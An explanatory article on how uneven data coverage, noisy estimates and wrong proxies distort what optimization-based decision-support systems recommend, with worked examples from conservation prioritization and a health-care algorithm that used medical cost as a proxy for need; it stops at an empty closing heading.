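# How uneven data coverage distorts what AI decision-support systems optimize

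## Decision-support systems, their objectives and the data behind them

A decision-support system is software that ranks or selects options for a human decision-maker, usually because the budget cannot cover all of them. For example, a conservation planner who can afford to protect a tenth of a country might use a program to find which tenth would shelter the most species. The program works from records of where people have seen each species. If birdwatchers have walked the west for decades and few people have surveyed the east, many eastern species may hardly appear in those records. The program can then rank western land first even though more species live in the east.

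In *Effects of occurrence data density on conservation prioritization strategies*, Cobos, Nuñez-Penichet and colleagues (2023) deliberately created uneven data coverage. They took about 533,000 records of 21 species of New World blackbirds and drew an imaginary border down the United States at about 102 degrees west. They kept every record on one side and a random 1% on the other, then made range maps from the records and ran them through Zonation, a widely used program that ranks land for conservation. Priorities moved toward the side with more data. The Gulf Coast and Florida, a priority area under the full data, dropped out when the team thinned the eastern records, even though only the data had changed. But thinner data sometimes raised a region's rank. Part of the central Midwest ranked very low when the east had all its records and very high when it had 1% of them. Similar contrasts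 in data exist at real borders, and the team cites those between the United States and Mexico and between Australia and New Guinea.

### Objectives and proxies

Inside a decision-support system, an optimizer searches for the option or allocation with the best score, and a formula called the objective determines the score. prioritizr's *Package overview*, the introduction to a free conservation-planning program, sets out a common form of the problem. The planner cuts the study area into planning units, often squares or hexagons. Write xᵢ = 1 if unit i joins the reserve network and xᵢ = 0 if it does not, cᵢ for the cost of the unit, aₛᵢ for the amount of species s that lives there, and bₛ for the amount of that species the planner wants to secure. The optimizer then looks for the units that

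minimize Σᵢ cᵢxᵢ, subject to Σᵢ aₛᵢxᵢ ≥ bₛ for every species s.

In words, it looks for the cheapest network that meets every target. Other objectives fix the budget and maximize what the network holds.

Nobody knows the true values of aₛᵢ, so the planner enters an estimate drawn from records, such as the area of suitable habitat on a map. This estimate is a proxy, a recorded quantity used in place of the one that matters. Costs often need a proxy too, and planners may enter human population density where land prices are missing. Objective misspecification is a mismatch between the formula the optimizer maximizes and what the people responsible want. Some mismatch is unavoidable, since planners want living populations to survive and the formula counts mapped habitat. The mismatch does most damage when it is larger for some options than for others, because it then changes how they rank.

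### Noise, uneven coverage and the wrong proxy

People often speak of "bad data" as if it were one problem. It is at least three, and they need different repairs.

Random noise consists of errors that fall in every direction, regardless of place or group. For example, one volunteer might log a plant two kilometers too far north and another too far south. With enough records, such errors largely cancel out.

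Coverage is the share of what exists in a group or place that the records capture. It depends on observation effort, the amount of looking, testing or reporting behind the records. Where effort is low, the records consistently understate what is there, because a species that nobody looked for counts as absent or scarce. Gathering more records by the same habits does not help, since a thousand new sightings from the same roadside still leave an unvisited valley without records. *Harnessing artificial intelligence to fill global shortfalls in biodiversity knowledge* (Pollock, Kitzes and colleagues, 2025) reports that records in the Global Biodiversity Information Facility (GBIF), an international pool of species sightings and specimens, lean toward popular birds, the Northern Hemisphere and land near roads.

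If a system uses the wrong proxy, its records can be complete and exact but measure something other than its objective. A perfect map of where birds live will mislead a planner who wants to save plants that grow elsewhere. An exact hospital bill shows what a patient's care cost, which can differ considerably from how ill the patient was.

One analysis can suffer from both of the last two faults. *Spatial conservation prioritisation in data-poor countries* (2020) reports a test of Zonation under 2,560 combinations of settings. The result depended most on which group of species was used to represent the rest, and second most on the correction for sampling bias. Fixing either fault would have left the other in place. Some errors that look like noise are also systematic, and *Evaluation of the ecological niche model approach in spatial conservation prioritization* (2019) describes one such danger.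 If observers regularly mistake a common species for a rare one, the rare one's map fills with places where it does not live, and a reserve designed to include it can miss it.

### Why a perfect score can hide the fault

Uneven coverage is hard to see because it does not show up in the optimizer's output. prioritizr uses exact solvers, which are certain to find the best solution if given enough time. This is an advance over older search methods, which cannot measure how far a solution is from the best one. But the solution is guaranteed to be the best only for the formula and numbers that the planner supplied. An exact solver working from the thinned blackbird records would have returned the best possible network for those records and met every target on paper.

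The usual checks draw on the same records. Zonation, for instance, produces curves showing how much of each species' range the top-ranked land would hold, but it takes that range from the input map. Cobos and colleagues found that their thinning had cut the ranges of widespread species short at the imaginary border. They write that an expert would spot such a cut at once for American birds, but that it might go unnoticed in an analysis of thousands of little-known species. When the team made the analysis more realistic by including existing reserves and heavily used land, the priority maps grew more intricate. They concluded that the added detail had obscured the effect of the thinning without removing it.

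Agreement with earlier priorities is also weak evidence that a new ranking is sound. Reddy and Dávalos (2003), in *Geographical sampling bias and its implications for conservation priorities in Africa*, studied 78,083 records of African songbirds and their relatives and found that collectors had concentrated their work in and immediately around areas that conservationists later named as priorities. The collectors may have known where the birds were, or the areas may have become priorities because collectors had gone there. In either case, a new ranking built on the same records would match the old one.

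### Conservation

Conservation planners decide where to spend money and which areas of land or sea to protect. They use records of sightings and specimens, each with a place and a date. Volunteers now supply most of these records, and others come from museum collectors and professional surveyors. Selecting an area for protection benefits the species there but can burden people who farm or fish in it.

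Prioritization programs usually use the output of a species distribution model rather than raw sightings. This statistical model predicts where a species lives from sighting records and environmental maps. It learns which climates, soils or habitats are associated with the sightings and marks similar places as suitable. Most sighting records don't show where people looked and found nothing, so unless the modeler adds information about observation effort, the model cannot distinguish unsuitable places from unvisited ones.

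Marxan, which its makers call the most widely used conservation planning software in the world, uses these maps to search for the cheapest set of areas that meets a target for each species, much as in the formula above. It searches by simulated annealing, making many random changes to a candidate network and becoming less likely over time to accept those that worsen the score. Australian authorities used it to rezone the Great Barrier Reef Marine Park. The Marxan team states on its website that the program "does not consider uncertainty in the data."

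Zonation needs no targets. In the procedure that Moilanen, Lehtinen and colleagues (2022), in *Novel methods for spatial prioritization with applications in conservation, land use planning*, describe, the program starts with the whole landscape and calculates how much biodiversity the loss of each map cell would cost. It removes the cells that cost least, updates what remains of every species' range, and repeats until no cells remain. The last to go have the highest priority. (The newest version reaches practically the same ranking by a faster route.) The loss for cell i is

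Mᵢ = (Σⱼ |wⱼrᵢⱼ|ᵖ)^(1/p),

where rᵢⱼ is the share of species j's remaining range that lies in the cell and wⱼ is the weight the planner gives that species. The exponent p sets how far the species with the most at stake dominates. Suppose a cell holds 10 percent of the remaining range of one species and 5 percent of another's, with equal weights of 1. With p = 1 the program adds the shares and the loss is 0.15; with p = 2, the default, it is about 0.11; with p infinite only the larger share counts, and the loss is 0.10.

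Gaps in the maps affect this formula's results in two ways. If a map leaves a species out of a cell, that species adds nothing to the cell's value. Because the formula uses each cell's share of a species' range, a map that omits half the range also doubles the share of every remaining cell, so the well-surveyed half gets too much priority.

The two approaches give different answers even on identical maps. Cavalcante, Kujala and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating trade-offs between species targets and average coverage in spatial conservation planning*, ran Zonation and a target-based method in prioritizr on five datasets, with the same total area available to each method. The areas Zonation selected covered an average of 71 percent of a species' range, compared with 40 percent for the target-based method, but only the target-based method guaranteed every species its minimum coverage. Which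 method is better depends on what the planner wants. Both percentages refer to range on the input maps, so neither method has an advantage when the maps are wrong.

*Biodiversity and Artificial Intelligence* (Clutton-Brock, Ament and colleagues, 2022) uses a broad definition of AI that includes any algorithm that makes recommendations from a defined set of objectives. Marxan and Zonation meet this definition. Machine learning is now also used at both ends of the process. It draws the maps, using random forests (which combine many decision trees) and, more recently, neural networks that model thousands of species together. In *SAGE*, Arens, van Tiel and colleagues (2026) tested both on 5,771 plant species against plots where botanists had listed every plant present. Neither kind of model was consistently best, and average scores hid large differences between species.

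Machine learning is also used to decide which areas to protect. The program CAPTAIN learns which areas to choose, and in what order, by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error in a simulation. *Beyond Expected Value* (Quintero Ossa, Silvestro and colleagues, 2026) applied new versions of it to 583 marine species around New Zealand. The program could protect up to 17,000 map cells, which it selected fifty at a time. Without protection, 60 species were critically endangered at the end of the simulation, compared with five or six under the program's choices. The team cautions that these counts are the model's own projections. They rest on the same species distribution models that guided the choices, so an error in a species' map would distort both the plan and the estimate of how well it works.

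Language models are also entering decision support. Reynolds, Beery and colleagues (2024), in *The potential for AI to revolutionize conservation*, list AI conservation advisors among 21 promising ideas. Ammar, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and decision support in applied ecology*, describe language models that gather evidence for conservation decisions and agents that run whole analyses. They warn that these systems perform unevenly across languages and regions.

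### Health care and policing

Hospitals and health insurers use decision-support systems to choose patients for extra care, such as regular calls from a nurse or help with managing several illnesses at once. These systems use records of diagnoses, prescriptions, test results and payments, which clinicians and billing staff create. A record begins only when a patient reaches a clinic, so people who cannot afford a visit or live far from a doctor can look healthier in these records than they are. Being selected is a benefit, so the people harmed are typically those who are not selected. In the best-known case, a program used medical cost as a proxy for medical need.

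Police departments use decision-support systems to choose where to send patrols. The data consist of crimes that victims and witnesses report and offenses that officers discover themselves. A patrol may protect residents, but it also exposes them to more stops, searches and arrests. Dense records can therefore burden one neighborhood, while sparse records can leave victims in another without help. Policing also differs from other uses in that the officers sent out by the system produce some of its data, which can then shape the next round of patrols.

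### The order of work

The best first step in finding this fault, or judging a claim that it has been fixed, is to check what the objective counts. This often takes little more than the documentation, and if the proxy is wrong, better coverage will only measure the wrong thing more evenly. The second step is to map which species, places or people the records capture well, and how much observation effort produced those records. The third is to test whether the recommendation changes when the data change, since many gaps turn out not to affect it. The fourth is to look for feedback, because a system whose decisions determine where people look next can keep reinforcing its own mistakes. The people responsible can choose a suitable remedy only after these checks. They can correct the estimates for uneven effort, adopt a decision rule that allows for missing data, or pay for new observations where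 the records are thin.

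## Why an optimizer neglects what is poorly measured

When money or land is limited, an optimizer gains no score by spending it on something its objective leaves out, and can often gain some by moving it from there to something the objective counts. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models this process mathematically and works out when it does harm. The model covers things that the objective omits entirely. Uneven records often cause a milder fault, in which the objective counts everything but gives some things too little weight. Poor measurement can also make an option look better than it is.

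### Objectives that omit something

The model describes the world by L attributes. For a conservation planner, these might be the abundance of birds, flowering plants, insects and soil fungi. The world's true value to people, U, rises whenever any attribute rises. A constraint function, C, represents limited resources. It also rises with every attribute and must not exceed zero, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum value. People give the optimizer a proxy that depends on only J of the L attributes, and the optimizer changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as the constraint allows.

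The paper's example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the proxy. In the simulation, true value rose at first, leveled off and then fell quickly. It ended below its starting point whichever two attributes the proxy contained.

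Suppose an optimizer maximizes a proxy that counts revenue and engagement quality, while true value also includes diversity and well-being. The first two start at 3 each and the other two at 6 each, for a total of 18, and none can fall below zero. The optimizer raises the first pair and, when resources run short, takes them from the second. When all four attributes stand at 5, true value is 20, the highest possible. But the proxy is only 10 and can still rise, so the optimizer continues until revenue and engagement quality are at about 7.1 each and the other two are at zero. By then the proxy has more than doubled, from 6 to 14.1, while true value has fallen from 18 to 14.1.

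Theorem 1 of the paper generalizes the last step by showing that if the optimization settles at some point, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its floor there. To prove this, suppose the process had settled while an omitted attribute, such as soil fungi, was still above its floor. The optimizer could then lower that attribute slightly, which would free some resources without changing the proxy. It could use those resources to increase an attribute in the proxy, such as birds, and the proxy would rise. So the process had not reached the highest possible score and could not have settled.

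This proof holds however much people value fungi, as long as all attributes compete for the same resources and the optimizer raises the score as far as it can.

### When total value falls

Theorem 1 does not show that people end up worse off, since the gains in birds might outweigh the loss of fungi. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add a second theorem with two conditions. The first is that, for any given level of true value, a large enough change to the world in any direction would either require more resources than are available or leave the world worth less than that level. (In mathematical terms, the set of states that satisfy C ≤ 0 and are worth at least u is compact for every u.) Diminishing returns can produce this condition, because each further unit of resource used on an attribute adds less true value than the one before. The second is that at least one omitted attribute has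 a low enough minimum. When both hold, optimizing the proxy eventually pushes true value down to any given level, however low.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth (2026) objects that the floor may not be that low. In his example, true value is the sum of two attributes, x + y, and the proxy is x alone. Neither attribute can fall below zero, and the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The optimizer always ends with x at about 4.25 and y at zero. True value therefore falls from 6 to 4.25 for someone who started with 3 of each, but rises from 4 to 4.25 for someone who started with 2 of each, despite the loss of all their y. Neth also points out that the compactness condition excludes any measure of value that has a worst possible score.

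This objection matters in conservation, where losses have a limit because a population cannot fall below zero. Neth replaces compactness with a condition called Actual Balance. It holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every attainable state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. Fully optimizing the proxy then leaves people worse off than when they started. A planner can check this condition by asking, for example, whether the region would be worse off without pollinators however many birds it gained. A weaker condition, Minimal Balance, requires only that the best attainable state keeps some omitted attribute above its floor. The proxy's optimum is then not the best attainable state, but it may still improve on the present one.

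These results describe the end of the process and don't show how soon the harm begins. An exact solver, such as those in prioritizr, reaches that end in a single run. But a conservation plan controls only part of what happens to a species. If the plan omits a species, no land is chosen for it, and the plan can reduce its population only to the level that survives without that land. That population may be healthy in one place and nonexistent in another.

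### Updating the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies, the simpler of which is to forbid the optimizer from changing anything the proxy omits. Every gain in the proxy is then a gain in true value, but the rule is hard to apply to attributes that nobody has listed.

Their other remedy is to update the objective as the world changes. It relies on what they call sensitivity, roughly the true value gained by using one more unit of resource on an attribute. In the recommendation example, an attribute at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). At the start this is 1/6 for revenue and engagement quality and 1/12 for diversity and well-being, so the proxy happens to contain the two attributes most worth increasing. Once all four reach 5, their sensitivities are equal, and shifting resources any further does harm.

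The procedure is to build the proxy from the J attributes with the highest sensitivity, let the optimizer run briefly, and then choose the attributes again. Theorem 3 guarantees that, close enough to the starting point, any rise in such a proxy also raises true value. The guarantee assumes that the optimizer wastes nothing, lowering an omitted attribute only to raise one in the proxy. Without this assumption, the only safe choice against the worst case is to switch the optimizer off immediately. The optimizer must also change the world only a little between reviews. Improvement is guaranteed to continue until the J + 1 highest sensitivities are equal. If the proxy instead contains the most and the least sensitive attributes and everything else stays fixed, the process converges to the best attainable state.

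Neth objects that choosing the right attributes requires measuring all of them and their effect on true value, and people use a proxy because they lack those measurements. He suggests a less demanding rule: optimize the best available proxy, watch whether things are improving overall, and stop if they are getting worse. In conservation, even this rule needs some information about unrecorded species, since nobody will stop in response to a decline that no one has observed. Updating the objective is therefore most useful when an omitted attribute is expensive to measure but someone can still check it occasionally.

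### Counting everything at the wrong rate

An objective can also do harm without omitting anything. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) extended the model to proxies that rise with every attribute but trade them off at the wrong rates. They showed that if the attainable states are bounded, even the least valuable point on the frontier (the set of states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls) maximizes some proxy of this kind. For example, a restaurant's software might use a formula that rewards both meals served and customer satisfaction, yet scores highest when the restaurant serves as many meals as possible and satisfaction is at its lowest.

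The theorem shows only that such proxies exist, and the team says that how likely they are is still an open question. Unlike a proxy that omits attributes, such a proxy at least leads to the frontier and so wastes nothing. But the theorem does mean that adding the missing species to an objective is not enough if their weight is too low.

Uneven coverage assigns such weights. In the simplest model,

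recorded value = coverage × true value.

Suppose a type A region is worth 100 and has a coverage of 0.9, while a type B region is worth 120 and has a coverage of 0.3. The records then show 90 for A and 36 for B. If there are ten regions of each type, all at the same price, and the planner can afford ten, the optimizer selects every A and no B. The selected regions are worth 1,000 in total, but the ten B regions are worth 1,200, so the plan loses a sixth of the attainable value.

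The optimizer errs because the two coverages differ. If both were 0.3, the records would show 30 for A and 36 for B, and the optimizer would correctly prefer B. With coverages of 0.9 for A and 0.3 for B, a B region outranks an A region only if it is worth more than three times as much. Surveyors could correct the ranking by raising B's coverage above 0.75, where its recorded value passes A's 90.

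Dividing the budget reduces the distortion but does not remove it. Suppose the planner can split the money between the two kinds in any proportion, and spending x on a kind yields its value times √x, so returns diminish. The best split equalizes the gain from the last dollar spent on each kind, which makes spending proportional to the square of the value. With the true values, the ratio of spending on B to spending on A is 14,400 to 10,000, and B gets 59% of the money. With the recorded values, the ratio is 1,296 to 8,100, and B gets 14%. If the whole budget is 1, the split based on the records yields 100√0.86 + 120√0.14, or about 137. The best split yields about 156, so using the records loses about 12% of the attainable value.

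In this example, B has a third of A's coverage, and its funding relative to A's is a ninth of what it should be. The coverage gap is squared because returns grow with the square root of spending. If returns diminish more slowly, the gap is raised to a higher power, and the split moves closer to giving all the money to one of them.

The same arithmetic appears in research on hiring. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit and Differential Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2021) describes a model by Kleinberg and Raghavan in which a recruiter sees the true quality of candidates from one group, but sees the quality of the other group's candidates divided by a constant. When the constant is large, guaranteeing the undervalued group a place on the shortlist can raise the expected quality of the people on it. Similarly, reserving five of the ten places for region B would bring the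 total to 1,100, even if all the planner knew about coverage was that B was undercounted.

The A and B figures are invented, and only experiments on real conservation data can show how often gaps change a plan this much. The model also treats coverage as fixed, although earlier decisions can affect it, as in policing.

### When poor measurement inflates an option

Optimizers can overvalue what is poorly measured as well as undervalue it. In the cases above, they undervalue it because the records err in one direction. Other estimates are unbiased but noisy because they rest on few, widely scattered observations. Choosing the highest of these estimates favors options that were overestimated by chance.

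Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named this effect and measured its size. Suppose three options are all worth exactly zero and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so whoever picks it should expect to be disappointed by that amount. The expected disappointment is 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten. An optimizer that compares thousands of map cells has many more chances to encounter a large overestimate.

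The effect does not depend on the options being equal, as *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) briefly proves. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher, so its overestimate is at least as large. Since the truly best option's overestimate averages zero, the chosen option's average overestimate cannot be negative.

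Clear differences between the options reduce the disappointment, though less than the original paper reported. In a 2007 correction, Smith and Winkler replaced their figures for options with unequal values. When three options are worth −1, 0 and 1, the expected disappointment is 0.54 rather than the 0.22 first reported, even though the best option is chosen 73% of the time. When the values are 3 apart, it falls to 0.07. Shared errors also reduce it. If a faulty map inflates the estimate for every region equally, the planner will overestimate the plan's value, but the ranking will not change.

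The effect also occurs outside simulations. Companies test product changes on randomly chosen users, and Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) report in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that the estimated benefits of the changes selected for launch are often too high.

When some estimates are noisier than others, the curse changes which options are chosen as well as how far they fall short of their estimates. Emelianov and colleagues studied selection from two groups whose estimates differ in precision. If the groups are equally good and fewer than half the candidates can be selected, ranking by raw estimates selects too many from the noisier group. When more than half can be selected, it selects too few from that group, because noisy estimates fill the bottom of the ranking as well as the top. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, lists a related pattern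 in which small units occupy both ends of a ranking. For example, one extra case of a rare disease can move a village from the bottom of a table of disease rates to the top, but barely changes a large city's position.

### Shrinkage

The remedy that Smith and Winkler propose is to treat each estimate with some skepticism and combine it with what one would have expected beforehand. In the simplest case this means shrinkage, which moves an estimate toward an average:

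shrunk estimate = average + λ × (raw estimate − average).

The factor λ is the variance of the true values divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. Arbuzov calls it reliability, the share of a score's variance that reflects true quality. It is close to 1 for precise estimates, which hardly move, and close to 0 for very noisy ones, which move almost all the way to the average.

Suppose a country has equal numbers of well-surveyed and poorly surveyed regions. The true values in both groups follow a normal distribution with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. The errors have a standard deviation of 5 in the well-surveyed regions and 20 in the poorly surveyed ones, so λ is 0.8 for the former and 0.2 for the latter. A raw estimate of 130 becomes 124 for a well-surveyed region and 106 for a poorly surveyed one. If the planner can fund about 11% of all regions, three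 selection rules give these results:

| Selection rule | Well-surveyed regions funded | Poorly surveyed regions funded | Average true value of funded regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest raw estimates | 4% | 19% | 108.6 |
| Highest shrunk estimates | 19% | 4% | 112.4 |
| Equal share of each group | 11% | 11% | 111.4 |

Ranking by raw estimates leads to poorly surveyed regions being funded five times as often, although they are no better. The raw estimates of the funded regions average about 131, more than 20 points above their true value. Ranking by shrunk estimates exactly reverses the proportions. The regions selected are better, and their estimates are correct on average. Funding an equal share of each group comes close to that result without knowledge of the errors. Emelianov and colleagues proved that equal shares always beat ranking by raw estimates when the two groups are equally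 good and neither estimate is biased. Equal shares can never beat ranking by correctly shrunk estimates. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the analysis, found that equal shares can reduce quality if the decision-maker examines a shortlist closely before making the final choice.

Correct shrinkage keeps the poorly surveyed group's average at 100, so the group as a whole is not undervalued. But it hides the group's outstanding regions, because the data cannot separate them from ordinary regions whose measurement errors happened to raise their scores. For the people or species in an outstanding region, the outcome resembles neglect, and only better data can change it.

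Shrinkage does undervalue the whole group if the average is too low. Suppose a poorly surveyed region is worth 120, like others of its kind, but the planner shrinks every estimate toward a national average of 80. Even if the raw estimate is correct, a λ of 0.2 reduces it to 88. A well-surveyed region worth 100, with a λ of 0.8, becomes 96 and ranks higher despite being worth less. A planner can easily make this mistake when the average comes from the same incomplete records. Ben-Haim raises the broader problem of where a planner can get the distributions the method needs.

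Shrinkage also cannot repair a gap in coverage. In the A and B example, the recorded values average 63. Shrinking toward that average with the same factors moves B from 36 to about 58 and A from 90 to about 85, so A still ranks higher. The planner first has to correct for coverage, for instance by dividing B's 36 by 0.3 to recover 120. But the division also multiplies random errors, so an error of 6 in the recorded value becomes an error of 20 in the corrected one. If the planner then ranks the corrected estimates without shrinking them, it can overvalue a region that it previously undervalued.

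### Penalties for uncertainty

Some decision rules deliberately mark uncertain options down. In one that Ben-Haim describes, the planner sets a minimum acceptable value, and the rule ranks options by how many margins of error their estimates are above it. Suppose the minimum is 80, a well-measured region has an estimate of 100 with a margin of 10, and a poorly measured region has an estimate of 120 with a margin of 40. The well-measured region ranks first despite its lower estimate, because it is two margins above the minimum and the other region is only one. If the planner raises the minimum to 95, the order reverses, because the well-measured region is now only half a margin above the minimum and the other region is slightly more than half.

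Such caution can be reasonable when a bad outcome would be hard to reverse. But it puts poorly measured options at a disadvantage, and if the same rule guides decisions every year, it will keep favoring places because they are well studied.

The direction of the error therefore depends on what a decision-support system does where data are thin. If it enters a zero for an unvisited valley, it will undervalue the valley. If it enters a rough but unbiased estimate and ranks by the raw figure, the valley is too likely to reach the top of a short list. If it fills in an average, the result depends on which places were averaged. One system may do all of these in different parts of its data, for instance leaving out unstudied insects while extrapolating the ranges of rare birds from a handful of sightings.

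### When neglect does not follow

Gaps in the data do not worsen the choice between options that do not compete. If the planner in the A and B example could afford all twenty regions, the recorded values would not matter. Options can also avoid competing when one purchase serves several purposes. A forest reserve bought for its birds shelters beetles at no extra cost, so the optimizer would free no money by giving up the beetles, and the proof of Theorem 1 fails at that step. The beetles are still at risk if most of them live where the birds do not.

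Neglect can also be the right choice. Neth gives an example in which x + y cannot exceed 5, true value is x + 2y and the proxy is y alone. The optimizer sets y to 5 and x to 0. This also maximizes true value, because each unit of y takes the place of one unit of x and is always worth twice as much. An attribute does not need to be in the objective if the resources it would use always add more true value elsewhere.

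Planners most often rely on the assumption that unmeasured value rises and falls with measured value. If the unrecorded species in every region are worth twice as much as the recorded ones, for example, coverage is one third everywhere and the ranking is correct. The relationship has to hold across the options being compared, including the poorly surveyed ones, where there is the least evidence for it. It can also hold for one group of species and fail for another, so it matters a great deal which group represents the rest, as it did in the Zonation test described earlier.

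## Checking what the objective counts: medical cost as a measure of need

Anyone checking an objective can start by writing down what the people responsible want, which recorded quantity stands in for it, and which cases that quantity is likely to miss. The planner in the earlier example, who wanted to save plants but had a map of birds, might list dry valleys with many rare plants and few birds. Identifying such cases takes local knowledge more than statistics, and the planner then knows where to look for harm.

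In a machine learning system, the recorded quantity is usually the label, the outcome that developers train a model to reproduce. People who use the system may not know what the label is. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide for hospitals and insurers, gives the example of a team that calls its software a "risk engine" and believes that it predicts risk. An investigator has to read the developer's promotional material to learn that it predicts each patient's medical costs over the next year. The investigator finds the goal by asking what decision the score informs. This team uses the score to offer extra help to people whose health is likely to get worse, so the goal is to find health needs that extra help could meet.

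The guide lists other mismatches that its team found while working with hospitals, insurers and public agencies:

| System | Goal | Recorded quantity | Where they come apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing patients for extra care | Health needs | Total cost of care | Less money goes to Black patients with the same needs |
| Emergency triage | Conditions that need immediate attention | A nurse's rating and the resources the patient will probably use | Resource use varies with race and insurance among equally urgent cases |
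| Predicting missed appointments | Voluntary no-shows | Any earlier missed appointment | Some patients miss visits because they face barriers to getting there |
| Predicting new disease | Onset of the disease | A diagnosis code sent to an insurer | Coding varies with the doctor, the hospital's billing and the insurance |

The third question is also worth asking in reverse, because some people have the record without the thing it stands for, as missed appointments show.

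An analyst who has data on the goal can test a suspected mismatch. The analyst divides patients into bands by score, such as percentiles, and averages a measure of the goal for each group within each band. If two groups with the same score differ in need, patients in the group with greater need have to be sicker than those in the other group to get the same help. The *Playbook* advises repeating the comparison with several measures, because no single one captures health.

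### The care-management algorithm

In the best-known use of this comparison, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that chose patients for "high-risk care management." This care is expensive because it includes dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind scored about 200 million people in the United States each year. The paper did not name the product, but ICD10monitor's *A Tyranny of Algorithms* identified it as Impact Pro, made by Optum.

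The team obtained scores and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital, covering 2013 to 2015. The algorithm calculated each score from the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, and did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for enrollment. It referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether enrollment would help them.

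At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anemia, and higher cholesterol.

The team ran a simulation to translate the gap into places on the program. It compared the White patient just above the cut-off with the Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. The team repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The swaps raised the share of Black patients above the 97th percentile from 17.7% to 46.5%.

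The simulated share of 46.5% measures how large the disparity was. The paper's abstract presents it as the share that would result from remedying the disparity, and others have repeated that claim. But the simulation used patients' actual later health, which can't be known in advance, and exchanged patients only across racial lines. The paper's own retrained models, which had to predict health from earlier records, fell far short of 46.5%.

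### Why accurate cost predictions hid the gap

The program predicted cost well for both Black and White patients. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 a year for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who compared predicted with actual costs would have found almost no racial bias. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites the case as an example of how a poor proxy can make an evaluation look reassuring.

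Average spending would not have revealed the problem either. Care for Black patients cost more overall than care for White patients, $8,442 a year against $7,540, but Black patients also had more chronic conditions, 1.9 against 1.2. Among patients with the same number of conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Among those with the same specific illnesses, it still cost $1,144 less. Black patients also received less surgery and specialist treatment, and had more emergency visits and dialysis.

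Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending. Poorer patients may lack transport or be unable to leave work, even if they have insurance. Black patients may also trust the health system less or receive different treatment from doctors. The data do not show how much each reason contributed, but any of them would reduce spending even when patients need the same amount of care.

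Predicting cost more accurately would not make cost a better measure of need. As a hypothetical example, suppose a year's care costs $2,000 per chronic condition for White patients and $1,600 for Black patients. A White patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five will each cost $8,000. A system that predicted cost perfectly would give them the same score, even though the Black patient is sicker.

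The arithmetic is the same as for the A and B regions earlier, with cost capturing 80% as much need in one group as in the other, but here the cause was a wrong proxy rather than missing patients. Everyone in the sample had insurance, and the claims recorded what their care had cost, so adding more patients would have reproduced the gap in spending. The case is related to uneven coverage only because the proxy's error followed uneven access to care.

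### Changing the label

If the label is at fault, developers can keep the rest of the system and train it on something else. Obermeyer and colleagues built three models that differed only in their label: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. They trained the models on two thirds of the patients and tested them on the rest, without using race as an input. The table describes the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile:

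| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients in the selected group. The group accounted for about 40% more of the chronic conditions and about a quarter less of the costs, while its share of avoidable costs hardly changed. A hospital that compared the two models by avoidable costs alone would have found them almost equal, and might have chosen either without noticing the difference in how many Black patients they selected.

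Human review did much less than a new label to increase the share of Black patients in the program. Of the people who entered, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked people at random among those with similar scores, the share would have been 18.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have made it 26.9%. The doctors had extra information about their patients, but the score still largely determined who got in.

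The team also took its results to the developer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients nationwide. Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the developer and the researchers replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

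This is strong evidence that the fault was not limited to one hospital and that a developer could reduce it without rebuilding the system, but weaker evidence that patients benefited. The trial measured success by counting chronic conditions, which the new index was partly designed to predict, and the paper describes a rollout only as a future goal. ICD10monitor likewise wrote that Optum was reportedly recalibrating the tool.

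### Diagnoses also depend on access to care

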